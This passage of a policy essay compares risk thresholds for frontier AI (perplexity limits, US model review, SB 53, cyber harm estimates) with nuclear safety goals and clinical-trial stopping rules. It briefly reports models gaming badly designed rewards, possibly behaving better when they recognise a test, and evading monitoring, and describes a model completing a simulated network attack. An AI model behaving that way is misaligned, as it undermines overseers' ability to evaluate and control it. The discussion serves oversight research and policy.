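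He proposed "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example of a milestone was a successor to the current monitoring of models' written reasoning, which he expected to become less reliable as models improved.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, followed on 30 November and presented the idea as a limit on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman would loosen the limits as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and would require developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. They would base the first limit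 on whether people can still monitor what models do. They did not say where to set it, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

So the proposal had a measure and the outline of a response, but no threshold level, no test and no designated decision-maker. Its appeal lies mostly in the measure, a single number that covers many abilities, saturates more slowly than a benchmark, and is available before reinforcement learning begins. The measure might also provide warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test, which a capability threshold cannot do.

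### What a perplexity limit would miss

Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining and can make a model far more capable without changing its pretraining loss. Kaplan illustrated this with OpenAI's models and Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
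| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had the same loss of 0.279, while their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.5. This seems to me the strongest objection to a limit on perplexity alone, although the "other measurements" Pachocki mentions might answer it.

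Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token. If a model gives a whole word a probability of 1/4, its perplexity on that word is 4. If it splits the word in two and gives each half a probability of 1/2, its perplexity is 2, although it has predicted the word equally well. A common limit on perplexity per token would therefore bind Anthropic sooner. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this was not hard, and they are probably right, since developers can measure loss per character instead. Developers would still need a shared sample of text that no company had trained on.

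Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thought the scores were useful even without such a sample, because they show how fast each company's own models are improving. He also reported a concern that the recent acceleration might be a measurement artefact. He doubted that it was, but OpenAI had admitted its sample was small.

A limit would also give companies a reason to make the score look worse. Kaplan listed several ways to do this that wouldn't necessarily weaken the finished product, such as changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining or adding a second training objective. Customers don't pay for low pretraining loss, so a company loses almost nothing by raising it. A company could look weaker on a broad capability index only by selling a worse product or lying about the results. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post,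 agreed that perplexity would be easy to game. Davidmanheim thought it would be harder to game than most alternatives, except by deliberate sabotage.

Kaplan's remaining worry was that developers would respond to a cap by giving smaller pretrained models much more reinforcement learning. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for this kind of training, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to raise its score in ways its developers did not want. In the company's automated audits, misaligned behaviour fell as the pretrained model grew, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Claude Fable 5.2.

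Those audits are weak evidence. They cover four models, and Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved better because it recognised the test. Kaplan acknowledged that stronger pretraining also makes models harder to monitor, because models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning. He expected the models that do the monitoring to improve as well.

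Kaplan's alternative keeps pretraining loss as an early warning and adds a capability index, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would test unreleased models. Companies might also wait some days before using a new internal model for research. The plan answers Mowshowitz's complaint, made four days earlier, that Anthropic had not named a concrete alternative. But it does not set a threshold either, and companies would also have to agree on what to do when the measures give conflicting results.

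### Government review in 2026

The US government had restricted specific models without publishing a numerical threshold. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement.

Two early critics faulted the order for opposite reasons. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought it created a framework for workable regulation but failed to make it mandatory. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objected that the order relied on broad executive discretion and sought to bypass ordinary rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a draft, takes comments and can be challenged in court.

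Events soon supported Heath. On 12 June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models by using export controls, which normally govern what technology may leave the country. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the result a de facto licensing system. Developers could decline the voluntary review, but they now knew that the government had other ways to take a model off the market.

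By 13 October the administration had not published the framework. Conner listed basic open questions, including which models it covered, who had access to it, and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it. The public therefore knew roughly when the government wanted to see a model, but not what the government tested for, what result would delay a release, or what a company could do to lift a restriction.

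Some secrecy is reasonable. A developer that knew the exact test questions could train a model to pass them, and detailed results might help an attacker. Neither reason applies to the list of models that need review or to a general description of the findings that would hold back a model's release.

The uncertainty bothered the companies too. Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside* reported doubts about what developers would gain or risk by submitting models voluntarily. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that by the end of June some in the industry wanted the kind of regulation Biden had favoured. In September OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory rules based on capability, and Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) called for shared standards on when development should slow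 or stop.

### Numbers, discretion and ways to combine them

Of these limits, only government discretion took finished models off the market. Officials can also act on a danger that nobody specified in advance, as Anthropic did when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview without a cyber threshold. But they can use the same power to favour or punish a company, or to overreact, and without published criteria an outsider cannot tell such a decision from a sound one. With a compute threshold, a company knows years ahead which duties it will face, and a court can decide whether it has met them, though the threshold gradually stops identifying the models that matter.

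The European law combines the two better than the American rules do. A fixed number covers most of the leading models automatically, and the Commission can add a model that the number misses or revise the number without a new law. This works only if officials use those powers in time. At sixfold a year, the figure in place at the start of a two-year review would be 36 times too high by the end.

Regulators could instead define the frontier relative to the best current models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. Better algorithms don't make that definition obsolete. But a model that could help someone build a weapon stops counting as frontier after a year or so, once stronger models appear, even though it is no less dangerous. A relative definition suits rules about new and poorly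 understood systems, but known dangers also need an absolute threshold.

Brundage and colleagues also suggest that independent auditors check decisions that depend on confidential evidence. The auditors would examine a company's unpublished tests and internal records, then publish conclusions that others could rely on. An outside body could check government review in the same way, by reading the secret criteria and reporting whether officials had applied them consistently. The two most demanding levels of audit that Brundage and colleagues describe are not yet feasible, including the one at which auditors could rule out serious deception by the company.

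An auditor would still need a standard for deciding whether a model can be released. The laws based on training compute don't provide one, because they determine which models get scrutiny, not how much danger is acceptable. California's law comes closest, since it defines a catastrophe by deaths and financial damage, but it lets each company decide what likelihood of catastrophe is acceptable.

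## Putting a number on acceptable risk: nuclear reactors and AI-assisted cybercrime

California's law leaves open how much risk is acceptable, a question American nuclear regulators also faced. In 1954 Congress required them to ensure "adequate protection" of the public but left them to decide what that meant. For two decades they approved reactors without stating how much risk remained, partly because nobody had a method for calculating it until 1975. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set a numerical target for risk. Some AI researchers now want to do the same for the misuse of AI models, and they have made the most progress on cybercrime, where they can learn from past attacks.

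### The safety goals of 1986

Pressure for a number grew after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, according to the NRC's official history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. An advisory committee proposed trial figures in 1980, and the Commission tested a version for two years before adopting the final policy.

The policy begins with two goals in words. A nuclear plant should add no significant risk to the life and health of any individual, and its risk to society should be comparable to or lower than that of other ways of generating electricity. Two numerical objectives then give "significant" a meaning:

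- For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents.
- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.

If a person's chance of dying in an accident is 5 in 10,000 a year, the plant may add up to 5 in 10 million, or 0.1% of that risk. The Commission thought 0.1% low enough that neighbours would have no special reason to worry, though it did not regard every higher figure as significant. Many in the industry had wanted 1%. The Commission chose the figure by judging what people would accept, and anyone could understand the baseline.

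Nobody can observe a risk that small, so the staff needed figures that applied to the reactor itself. In 1990 the Commission endorsed a benchmark of less than one core-damage accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation, which had appeared in its early drafts but not in the 1986 policy. A fleet of 100 reactors that only just met this benchmark would have one such accident a century on average. The staff added that if the core was damaged, the containment around it should have at most a one in ten chance of failing.

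The 1986 policy also suggested that a "large release" of radioactivity should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but it did not define "large". In 1993, after years of work, the staff concluded that any definition would make this limit several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives. The Commission let them stop trying to define the term, so the figure never became usable.

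### How engineers estimate the risk of a meltdown

Engineers calculate these frequencies with two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts from an initial problem, such as a power cut, and branches at each safety system according to whether it works. A fault tree starts from the failure of one system and traces back to the broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it. Engineers multiply the probabilities when several things must all go wrong, and add the probabilities when any one of those things is enough. Adding is close to correct when the probabilities are small.

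Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, each of its two backup generators fails to start 2% of the time, and operators fail to restore power in time in 10% of cases. (These figures are invented.) If the failures are independent, the frequency of core damage by this route is

0.05 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.000002 a year,

or once in 500,000 years. The engineers repeat this for every route they can think of and add up the results. But suppose a flood or a repeated maintenance error can disable both generators at once, with a probability of 0.2%. The chance of losing both rises from 0.04% to about 0.24%, and the estimate becomes six times as high. The plant could run for its whole life without an accident that revealed which estimate was better.

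Real estimates have moved by more than that. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a nonprofit critical of how the NRC uses these calculations, cites Sequoyah and Watts Bar, two Tennessee plants with the same design and owner. In the original calculations, an accident at Watts Bar was about 13 times as likely as one at Sequoyah. After recalculation, it was only twice as likely. The group also cites a backup shutdown system in General Electric's reactors that is highly reliable in theory but has been much less reliable in practice.

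The NRC's advisers urged caution in 1987 because data vary and may not apply to the plant in question, experts understand severe accidents imperfectly, and every analysis leaves something out. The Commission had also left sabotage out of its 1983 goals because it saw no basis for measuring that risk, but a threshold for AI misuse has to cover deliberate harm.

### Goals instead of pass marks

In 1990 the Commission decided that the uncertainties were still too large for the figures to serve as "licensing standards or requirements". To get a licence, a plant had to comply with detailed rules on design, construction, testing and operation. The safety goals helped the Commission judge whether those rules, taken together, were strict enough.

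The safety goals also helped the NRC decide when to demand changes at existing plants. The staff estimated how far a proposed requirement would reduce the frequency of core damage. If the reduction was at least one in 10,000 per reactor-year, they considered it clearly substantial and went on to compare the requirement's costs with its benefits. NRC staff later said the policy was "not a regulation" but had influenced the agency's decisions.

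This was a sensible use of poor estimates. With a pass mark, an error of a factor of ten could lead regulators to license a dangerous reactor or close a safe one. When regulators compare the same plant before and after a change, some of the error affects both figures and may cancel out. Plant owners also have less reason to skew an estimate that does not decide their licence. The drawback is that a licensed plant did not necessarily meet the goals. The Commission still judged "adequate protection" case by case.

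### Risk thresholds for AI

Koessler and colleagues recommend something similar for AI. They want companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, but not as the sole basis for release decisions. They argue that a company can easily ignore a risk estimate unless it has agreed beforehand what the estimate will affect. They also like that a limit on harm leaves developers free to find better or cheaper safeguards, whereas a rule that prescribes particular safeguards may stay in force after those safeguards are no longer useful.

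Another common objection, besides the poor quality of the estimates, is that AI, like electricity, has so many uses that its developers can't foresee or take responsibility for all of them. Koessler and colleagues reply that regulators can limit the thresholds to certain harms, especially single events that cause large-scale damage and for which no other company could be held responsible.

The objection that nobody knows where to set the level is harder to answer. Regulators in other industries have set limits by looking at the risks people accept in everyday life, copying each other or, occasionally, weighing costs against benefits. The yearly probability they accept for an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. An AI company copying an established standard could therefore choose from limits that differ by a factor of up to 100,000.

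The company would also have to decide what to compare its model with. For a danger that already exists, such as cybercrime, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit the marginal risk, meaning the increase the model causes. They would state it in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than the same percentage rise in deaths from shark attacks.

The NRC's objectives also limit an addition to existing risk, but the background risk of accidents and cancer changes slowly and does not depend on what other power companies build. The background risk for AI depends on whether it includes models already on sale, or those that competitors are about to release. Suppose three companies have similar models, and releasing any one of them alone would lead to 1,000 extra attacks a year. The first release adds 1,000 attacks and the other two add very few, so each company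 has an incentive to treat its own release as a later one. If each includes its competitors' expected models in the background risk, all three can call their own added risk small and release. Koessler and colleagues warn of this reasoning but do not settle which models the background risk should include.

### The price of a ransomware attack

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to express the AI companies' different thresholds in a common unit, expected harm. For each kind of attack, they calculate

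expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success.

They estimate how much of this harm AI adds for each of ten kinds of cyberattack, from phishing to the disruption of critical infrastructure, then sum the estimates and scale the total by how openly the developer releases the model.

One of the ten is ransomware against large companies, in which criminals lock a company's systems and demand payment. For a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, available to the public, the calculation is

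50,000 × 0.10 × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion a year.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year without AI | 50,000 | Assumed |
| Extra attempts due to AI, as a share of those | 10% | Assumed |
| Chance that an extra attempt succeeds | 60% | Measured in a simulated network |
| Harm per successful attack | $4 million | Assumed |

Anterola and colleagues chose the number of attempts and the harm per success so that the total harm from all ten kinds of attack would be $500 billion, an outside estimate of the annual global cost of cybercrime, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The 60% comes from a test in which Mythos Preview completed 6 of 10 attempts at a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. But the test involved taking over the network, not extorting money, and success in a simulation does not establish how often criminals would succeed against real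 companies.

Anterola and colleagues also estimated the chance of success by multiplying the probabilities of the separate stages of an attack, taken from an earlier study of ransomware, and got 8.4%. With that figure the answer falls from $12 billion to about $1.7 billion, and if worldwide losses are also at the bottom of their range, to about $340 million. They acknowledge the sevenfold disagreement but don't resolve it. The 8.4% figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of their model, which assumes that ransomware gangs without AI already succeed half the time.

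The calculation also counts only the extra attacks. If existing attackers used the model too, and their success rate rose from 50% to 60%, that would add $20 billion. Depending on these assumptions, the estimate of extra ransomware damage from the same model ranges from $0.3 billion to $32 billion a year.

The totals for all ten kinds of attack depend heavily on who can use the model:

| Who has access | Extra harm a year, central estimate |
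|---|---|
| Anyone, with weights to download | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, through the developer's servers | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone, with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted users only | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's own staff | under $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues compare these totals with a reference level of $1 billion a year. All three kinds of public access exceed it, even if worldwide losses are at the low end, and vetted access stays below it. But Anterola and colleagues assumed the factors that separate the rows, because nobody has published good measurements of how well vetting keeps criminals out. The most useful result is a target for auditors, who could ask whether a company has cut harmful use to about 1.5% of what public access would allow, the level needed to get below $1 billion.

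About 73% of the $67.9 billion comes from phishing, simple malware and other common crimes rather than from the simulated attack. Anterola and colleagues assumed that AI would increase attempts at these common crimes by 10% to 20%. By their figures, a model that failed all ten runs of the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion in harm a year, fifty times the reference level of $1 billion. A strict limit at that level would therefore have ruled out public access well before any model could complete the attack. The calculation also leaves out AI that helps defenders. If defensive AI prevented three-quarters of the added harm from common crimes, the total would be $30.7 billion.

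Anterola and colleagues call the figures illustrative and do not use them to decide releases. They instead propose a capability threshold, under which a developer should strengthen its safeguards once a model can complete the whole simulated attack at least some of the time using no more than 100 million tokens. No model had done so before 2026. They say this threshold would stand even if the harm estimates changed. Their approach resembles the one Koessler and colleagues recommend, except that the risk estimate did not really determine the capability level.

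Whether a model crosses even this simple threshold depends partly on how many times testers run it. Anterola and colleagues would require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, but with the type of interval they chose, a single success always meets that condition. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one success in 10 runs and a 92% chance in 50. Anterola and colleagues want testers to fix the number of runs beforehand but do not propose one.

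### Why there is no figure for biology

The same method produced no figure for biological weapons. Researchers can check and correct their cybercrime estimates using incident reports, victim surveys and simulated attacks. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found nothing comparable for any of the three inputs. There have been effectively no sophisticated biological attacks in modern times, nobody has observed how often a complete attempt succeeds, and casualty numbers are hypothetical. Experts can still give estimates, but there are no outcomes to check them against.

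Anterola and colleagues divided an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and proposed multiplying the chances of success at each stage to get the overall chance. AI models have so far helped most by providing information. Other stages depend more on materials, equipment and practical skill, and if an attacker has only a 1% chance of completing one of them, the overall chance cannot exceed 1%, however good the planning. This limit applies only while that stage remains so difficult. Laboratory automation may be making such stages easier, and an attacker who fails at one may have another way to complete it.

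No existing test fills the gap. Models already score near the maximum on some tests, and others cover only part of the process. Anthropic's trials with people come closest to covering all of it, but outsiders cannot repeat them. Anterola and colleagues could describe only what a future threshold might look like, such as a doubling of the attacker's chance of success that comes mainly from the hardest stages. Setting such a threshold would require expert estimates for each stage, made by a method that all the companies accept, and nobody has produced those yet. Anterola and colleagues were right not to publish a number without these estimates, because a company could have cited it as though it rested on evidence.

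### Two models in April 2026

Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026, completed 6 of 10 runs of the simulated network attack. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released on 23 April, completed 2 of 10 runs of the same attack. In an earlier evaluation, Mythos Preview had completed 3 of 10.

OpenAI had a written threshold for this kind of capability. It classified GPT-5.5 as High, added safeguards, set up a trusted-access programme and published the test results. Anterola and colleagues judge that Mythos Preview would also have met OpenAI's definition of High. But Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, so Mythos Preview's stronger result triggered no requirements under that policy.

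Ten runs are too few to establish how much better Mythos Preview was. If the two models had been equally capable, chance alone would have produced a gap at least this large about one time in six. Anthropic had no threshold but was no less careful than OpenAI, since it kept its model from general release. OpenAI's written threshold made its decision easier to check, because outsiders could compare the test results with a published definition and see which decision followed. The common threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose would have required stronger safeguards for both models.

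### What California counts as a catastrophe

The $1 billion reference level comes from California's SB 53, which defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025). The incident must also be of a kind the law lists, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control.

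California's frontier AI law uses a rough version of marginal risk. It excludes risks from publicly accessible information and harm to which the model did not materially contribute, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. Deciding how much a model must add before its contribution is material still requires judgement.

The words "single incident" also make a large difference. Most of the $67.9 billion in the cyber calculation would come from common crimes costing between $10,000 and $550,000 each, none of which is a catastrophe under SB 53, so Anterola and colleagues use the $1 billion only as a rough point of comparison. In biology, by contrast, companies have in mind harms far larger than 50 deaths, so a threshold designed around a pandemic could miss an attack that kills 60 people, which would count under the law.

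The definition sets a minimum for how severe an event must be, but no limit on how likely it may be. One company might accept a 1% chance a year of an incident that kills 51 people, and another only a one in a million chance. The words "foreseeable and material" may exclude far-fetched scenarios, but they do not determine which of those limits is acceptable. SB 53 penalises a company for failing to follow its own framework, not for setting a more permissive limit than its competitors. The break-even rule also requires the probability of the harm and the benefit of the release, and the law specifies neither.

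A single acceptable probability for everything above the minimum would not work well either. Fifty-one deaths and five million deaths are both catastrophes under the law, but the larger event would have to be about 100,000 times less likely to have the same expected number of deaths. The NRC avoided this problem by limiting the total risk a reactor adds for each neighbour, from accidents of any size. A legislature could set a similar limit for AI, perhaps as a fraction of the risks people already bear. Someone would then have to estimate a particular model's risk to show that it met the limit, and nobody can yet do that for biological weapons, the harm that worries companies most.

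## Stopping rules in clinical trials

The NRC kept its safety goals out of licensing partly because nobody could check the estimates against enough real accidents. In a clinical trial, by contrast, patients recover, decline or suffer side effects while the trial is running, so its designers can state beforehand which interim results should end it early. Statisticians have refined these stopping rules for more than half a century, and the rules are probably the most exact go/no-go thresholds in regular use. But in 2019 a stopping rule ended two large Alzheimer's trials because of a forecast that proved wrong for one of them.

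### Why repeated looks mislead

Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 5% of the time. One test of a useless treatment therefore misleads them 5% of the time. But if they test the data repeatedly as results come in, and stop at the first significant difference, chance has several opportunities to fool them. University of Washington's *Lecture 4*, part of a course on trial monitoring, gives the error rates:

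| Equally spaced looks at the data | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8.3% |
| 5 | 14.2% |
| 10 | 19.3% |
| 20 | 24.8% |

Five looks have a 14.2% chance of producing at least one false positive. This is lower than the 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 22.6% chance for five tests on entirely separate data, because each look reuses the data from the earlier ones. If the looks continued indefinitely, a false positive would be certain.

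### Boundaries for five looks

Statisticians measure the strength of a result by its z-score, which is the difference between the groups divided by the typical size of a chance difference. A single test at the 5% level requires a z-score of at least 1.96 in either direction. If researchers test the data several times during a trial, the required score must be higher to keep the overall chance of a false positive at 5%.

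In 1977 Stuart Pocock proposed raising it by the same amount at every look. Two years later Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a boundary that starts very high and falls as data accumulate. For five equally spaced looks, the critical values are:

| Look | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming | Significance level O'Brien-Fleming requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.413 | 4.562 | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 2.413 | 3.226 | 0.13% |
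| 3 | 2.413 | 2.634 | 0.84% |
| 4 | 2.413 | 2.281 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 2.413 | 2.040 | 4.1% |

The O'Brien-Fleming value at each look is 4.562 divided by the square root of the look's number, so the fourth is 4.562 ÷ 2 = 2.281. Pocock's boundary requires a significance level of about 1.6% at every look.

Both methods keep the overall false positive rate at 5%, but Pocock's makes it easier to stop early and harder to succeed at the end. A trial that runs to completion with a z-score of 2.2 succeeds under O'Brien-Fleming, as it would have if nobody had looked early, but fails under Pocock. *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, a textbook chapter, notes that many clinicians find such results hard to accept. Pocock himself later recommended against his method. O'Brien-Fleming's high early boundary also makes practical sense, because staff may still be learning the trial's procedures when the first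 results arrive.

An older and simpler rule, named after Haybittle and Peto, requires a z-score of 3 at every early look and 1.96 at the end. Its weakness is that the threshold drops suddenly at the final look. A trial could score 2.9 at the fourth of five looks, which is not enough to stop, then fall to 2.0 at the fifth and count as a success.

### Looks at times nobody can predict

The Pocock and O'Brien-Fleming boundaries assume a fixed number of equally spaced looks at the data, as Penn State's *Alpha Spending Function approach* explains. But in real trials, experts meet when they can, and the strength of the evidence depends on how many deaths or other outcomes have occurred by then, which can't be scheduled.

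Lan and DeMets (1983), in *Discrete sequential boundaries for clinical trials*, solved this by treating the permitted error, which statisticians call alpha, as a budget. Before the trial, its designers choose a curve that fixes how much of the budget they may have spent by the time any given share of the data is in. At each look, a statistician works out what share has arrived, reads the permitted total from the curve and calculates the critical value. The most popular curve imitates O'Brien-Fleming. If t is the share of the data so far, the error spent by then is

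α(t) = 4 × [1 − Φ(2.241 ÷ √t)],

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. At t = 1 this gives the full 5%. The University of Washington course applies the curve to a trial that will end after 200 deaths, with looks at irregular times:

| Deaths so far | Share of the data | Error spent so far | Critical value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | 29% | 0.006% | 4.00 |
| 110 | 55% | 0.5% | 2.81 |
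| 200 | 100% | 5% | 1.97 |

The last value is barely above 1.96, so the two early looks only slightly raise the evidence required at the final analysis. *Interim analysis* (Demets and Lan, 1994) extended the method to many other kinds of trial data.

The guarantee holds only if the timing of the looks at the data does not depend on the results. If experts see a near miss and call an extra meeting for the following month, the true error rate rises above 5%. When the timing is independent of the results, alpha spending is a good example of how to leave part of a threshold open. The trial's designers don't know when the looks will happen, but they fix in advance how the timing will change the significance level. OpenAI left its Critical safeguards open without any such formula, and had to settle the standard while a decision about the model was pending.

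### Benefit, harm and futility

A trial can have three kinds of stopping rule. A benefit rule ends it when the treatment is so clearly better that it would be wrong to keep giving other patients the alternative. A harm rule ends it when the treatment appears to be hurting people. A futility rule ends it when the trial is very unlikely to show a benefit even if it continues, which spares patients a treatment that probably doesn't work and saves money.

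The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) advises that stopping a trial for harm should usually require less proof than stopping it for benefit. Researchers can stop giving people an unproven drug without knowing exactly how dangerous it is. Stopping too soon on a false sign of harm may lose or delay a useful treatment, but waiting for proof of a real harm means that more volunteers suffer or die.

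The guidance allows an exception when a drug seems to be working but a worrying side effect also appears. It may then be right to continue the trial until researchers can measure the side effect precisely, because doctors will have to weigh it against the benefit. Repeated checks for harm produce false alarms, just as repeated checks for benefit do.

### The monitoring committee

Most people running a trial do not know which patients are getting the drug. If they did, they might treat the groups differently or alter the trial to suit the early results. The sponsor, usually the drug's maker, therefore often appoints an independent data monitoring committee, which may be the only group to see the results for each treatment as they come in. These committees typically have three to nine members, including doctors and at least one statistician, and meet once or twice a year.

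According to the FDA's guidance, committee members should have no continuing financial ties to the sponsor or its direct competitors, apart from their pay for this work, and no other role in the trial. People with strong known views about the treatment are usually unsuitable too. A written charter should set out the committee's questions, possible recommendations and procedures before anyone analyses interim data, and ideally before the first patient enrols. The committee should not redesign the trial after seeing the results. American rules require such a committee only for certain emergency research without patients' consent, but the FDA strongly recommends one wherever patients risk death or serious illness.

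This guidance is still a draft, and the final version remains the FDA's *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006). The FDA also published a draft, *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), on trials whose design can change in planned ways as results come in.

The committee makes recommendations and the sponsor decides, though sponsors almost always accept the advice. The stopping boundaries are guides for the committee, which may recommend continuing after a trial crosses one or stopping before it does. Pink Sheet's *Adaptive Clinical Trials* reported that the FDA's final 2019 guidance on adaptive trials also lets committees depart from the planned algorithm. A boundary usually covers one outcome, but the committee also has to consider side effects, data quality and news from other trials.

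This leaves the committee a lot of discretion, but self-interest can affect its decisions much less than it can when an AI company's own executives interpret the tests. The committee's members gain nothing from a favourable result, and if they depart from the boundary, everyone can see how unusual their decision is.

### The hormone trial of 2002

The Women's Health Initiative, an American research programme, tested whether combined oestrogen and progestin would protect healthy postmenopausal women from heart disease, as earlier observational studies had suggested. The trial enrolled 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 and was due to last about eight and a half years.

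The trial's designers thought the hormones might cause breast cancer, so they wrote a separate harm boundary for that disease. They allowed a 5% chance of falsely finding harm but only a 2.5% chance of falsely finding benefit. They also combined the main benefits and harms, including heart disease, strokes, cancers, hip fractures and deaths, into a global index so that the monitoring board would not judge the treatment on one disease alone.

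*Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* (Rossouw et al., 2002) reported the result. The board held its tenth interim review on 31 May 2002 and found that the z-score for breast cancer was 3.19 in the direction of harm, past the boundary of 2.32. The global index also pointed to overall harm. The board recommended stopping, and in July the trial's leaders told the women to stop taking the pills, after an average of 5.2 years.

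By then 166 women on hormones had developed invasive breast cancer, compared with 124 on placebo. For every 10,000 women taking the hormones for a year, there were about eight more breast cancers, eight more strokes, eight more blood clots in the lungs and seven more heart attacks or deaths from heart disease. There were also six fewer bowel cancers and five fewer hip fractures.

The rule worked as intended. The trial's planners had specified the harm, the threshold and the statistical test in advance, and the people responsible stopped the trial when the results crossed the boundary. Earlier, in 2000 and 2001, the board had participants told about increases in heart attacks, strokes and blood clots, though none had crossed a boundary. After the trial stopped, doctors still disagreed about how far its results applied to women in their early fifties, because the participants' average age was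 63.

### Why early success looks too good

A benefit boundary limits how often a useless treatment appears to work, but it does not ensure that the estimated size of the benefit is accurate. A trial stops early for benefit only when the estimate is unusually large, and chance has often inflated it.

*A Case Study in What Can Go Wrong* (Emerson, 2022), a statistician's case study of an Alzheimer's drug, gives figures for a trial with four looks at the data and an O'Brien-Fleming boundary. To stop the trial at the first look, the observed benefit must be four times as large as the benefit needed to succeed at the last look. If the true benefit is about twice what the last look requires, the trial will almost certainly succeed in the end, but it can stop at the first look only if the treatment appears at least twice as good as it is.

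*Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler et al., 2010) compared 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 trials of the same questions that had not. On average, the relative risk in the early-stopping trials was 0.71 times that in the others. If the other trials showed that a treatment cut the risk of death by 20% (a relative risk of 0.80), the matching early-stopping trial would typically show a cut of 43% (0.80 × 0.71 ≈ 0.57). The gap was largest in trials with fewer than 500 deaths or other outcome events, and formal stopping rules did not remove it.

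Comparing trials that stopped early for benefit with those that didn't overstates the bias somewhat. Chance favoured the treatment less than usual in the group that didn't stop early, so that group's average effect is probably a little too low. But small trials that stop early clearly do exaggerate the benefit, and a doctor weighing it against side effects needs to know its true size.

### How a forecast stopped the aducanumab trials

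Aducanumab is an antibody that clears amyloid plaque, a protein deposit in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. In 2015 its maker, Biogen, began two identical trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, each with about 1,640 patients in the early stages of the disease. Both compared a high dose, a low dose and a placebo over 78 weeks. The main outcome was impairment in memory, judgement and everyday life, scored from 0 to 18.

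The futility rule used conditional power, the probability, given the data so far, that the finished trial will show a significant benefit. According to Biogen's account of the trials, *Two Randomized Phase 3 Studies of Aducanumab in Early Alzheimer's Disease* (Budd Haeberlein, Aisen and colleagues, 2022), both trials would count as futile if conditional power was below 20% for every dose in both trials.

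Conditional power always depends on an assumption about patients whose results are not yet in. Take an invented trial, halfway through, with a z-score of 1.0:

| Assumed effect in the second half | Conditional power |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| Same as in the first half | 22% |
| What the designers hoped for (enough for 90% power) | 70% |

Under a 20% rule, the same data would stop the trial on the first assumption and let it continue on the other two.

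Biogen's statisticians pooled the results of the two trials so far and assumed that future patients in both would benefit as much as the average patient had. Pooling reduces the influence of chance if the drug works about equally well in both trials, and the statisticians did not expect a large difference because the designs were identical.

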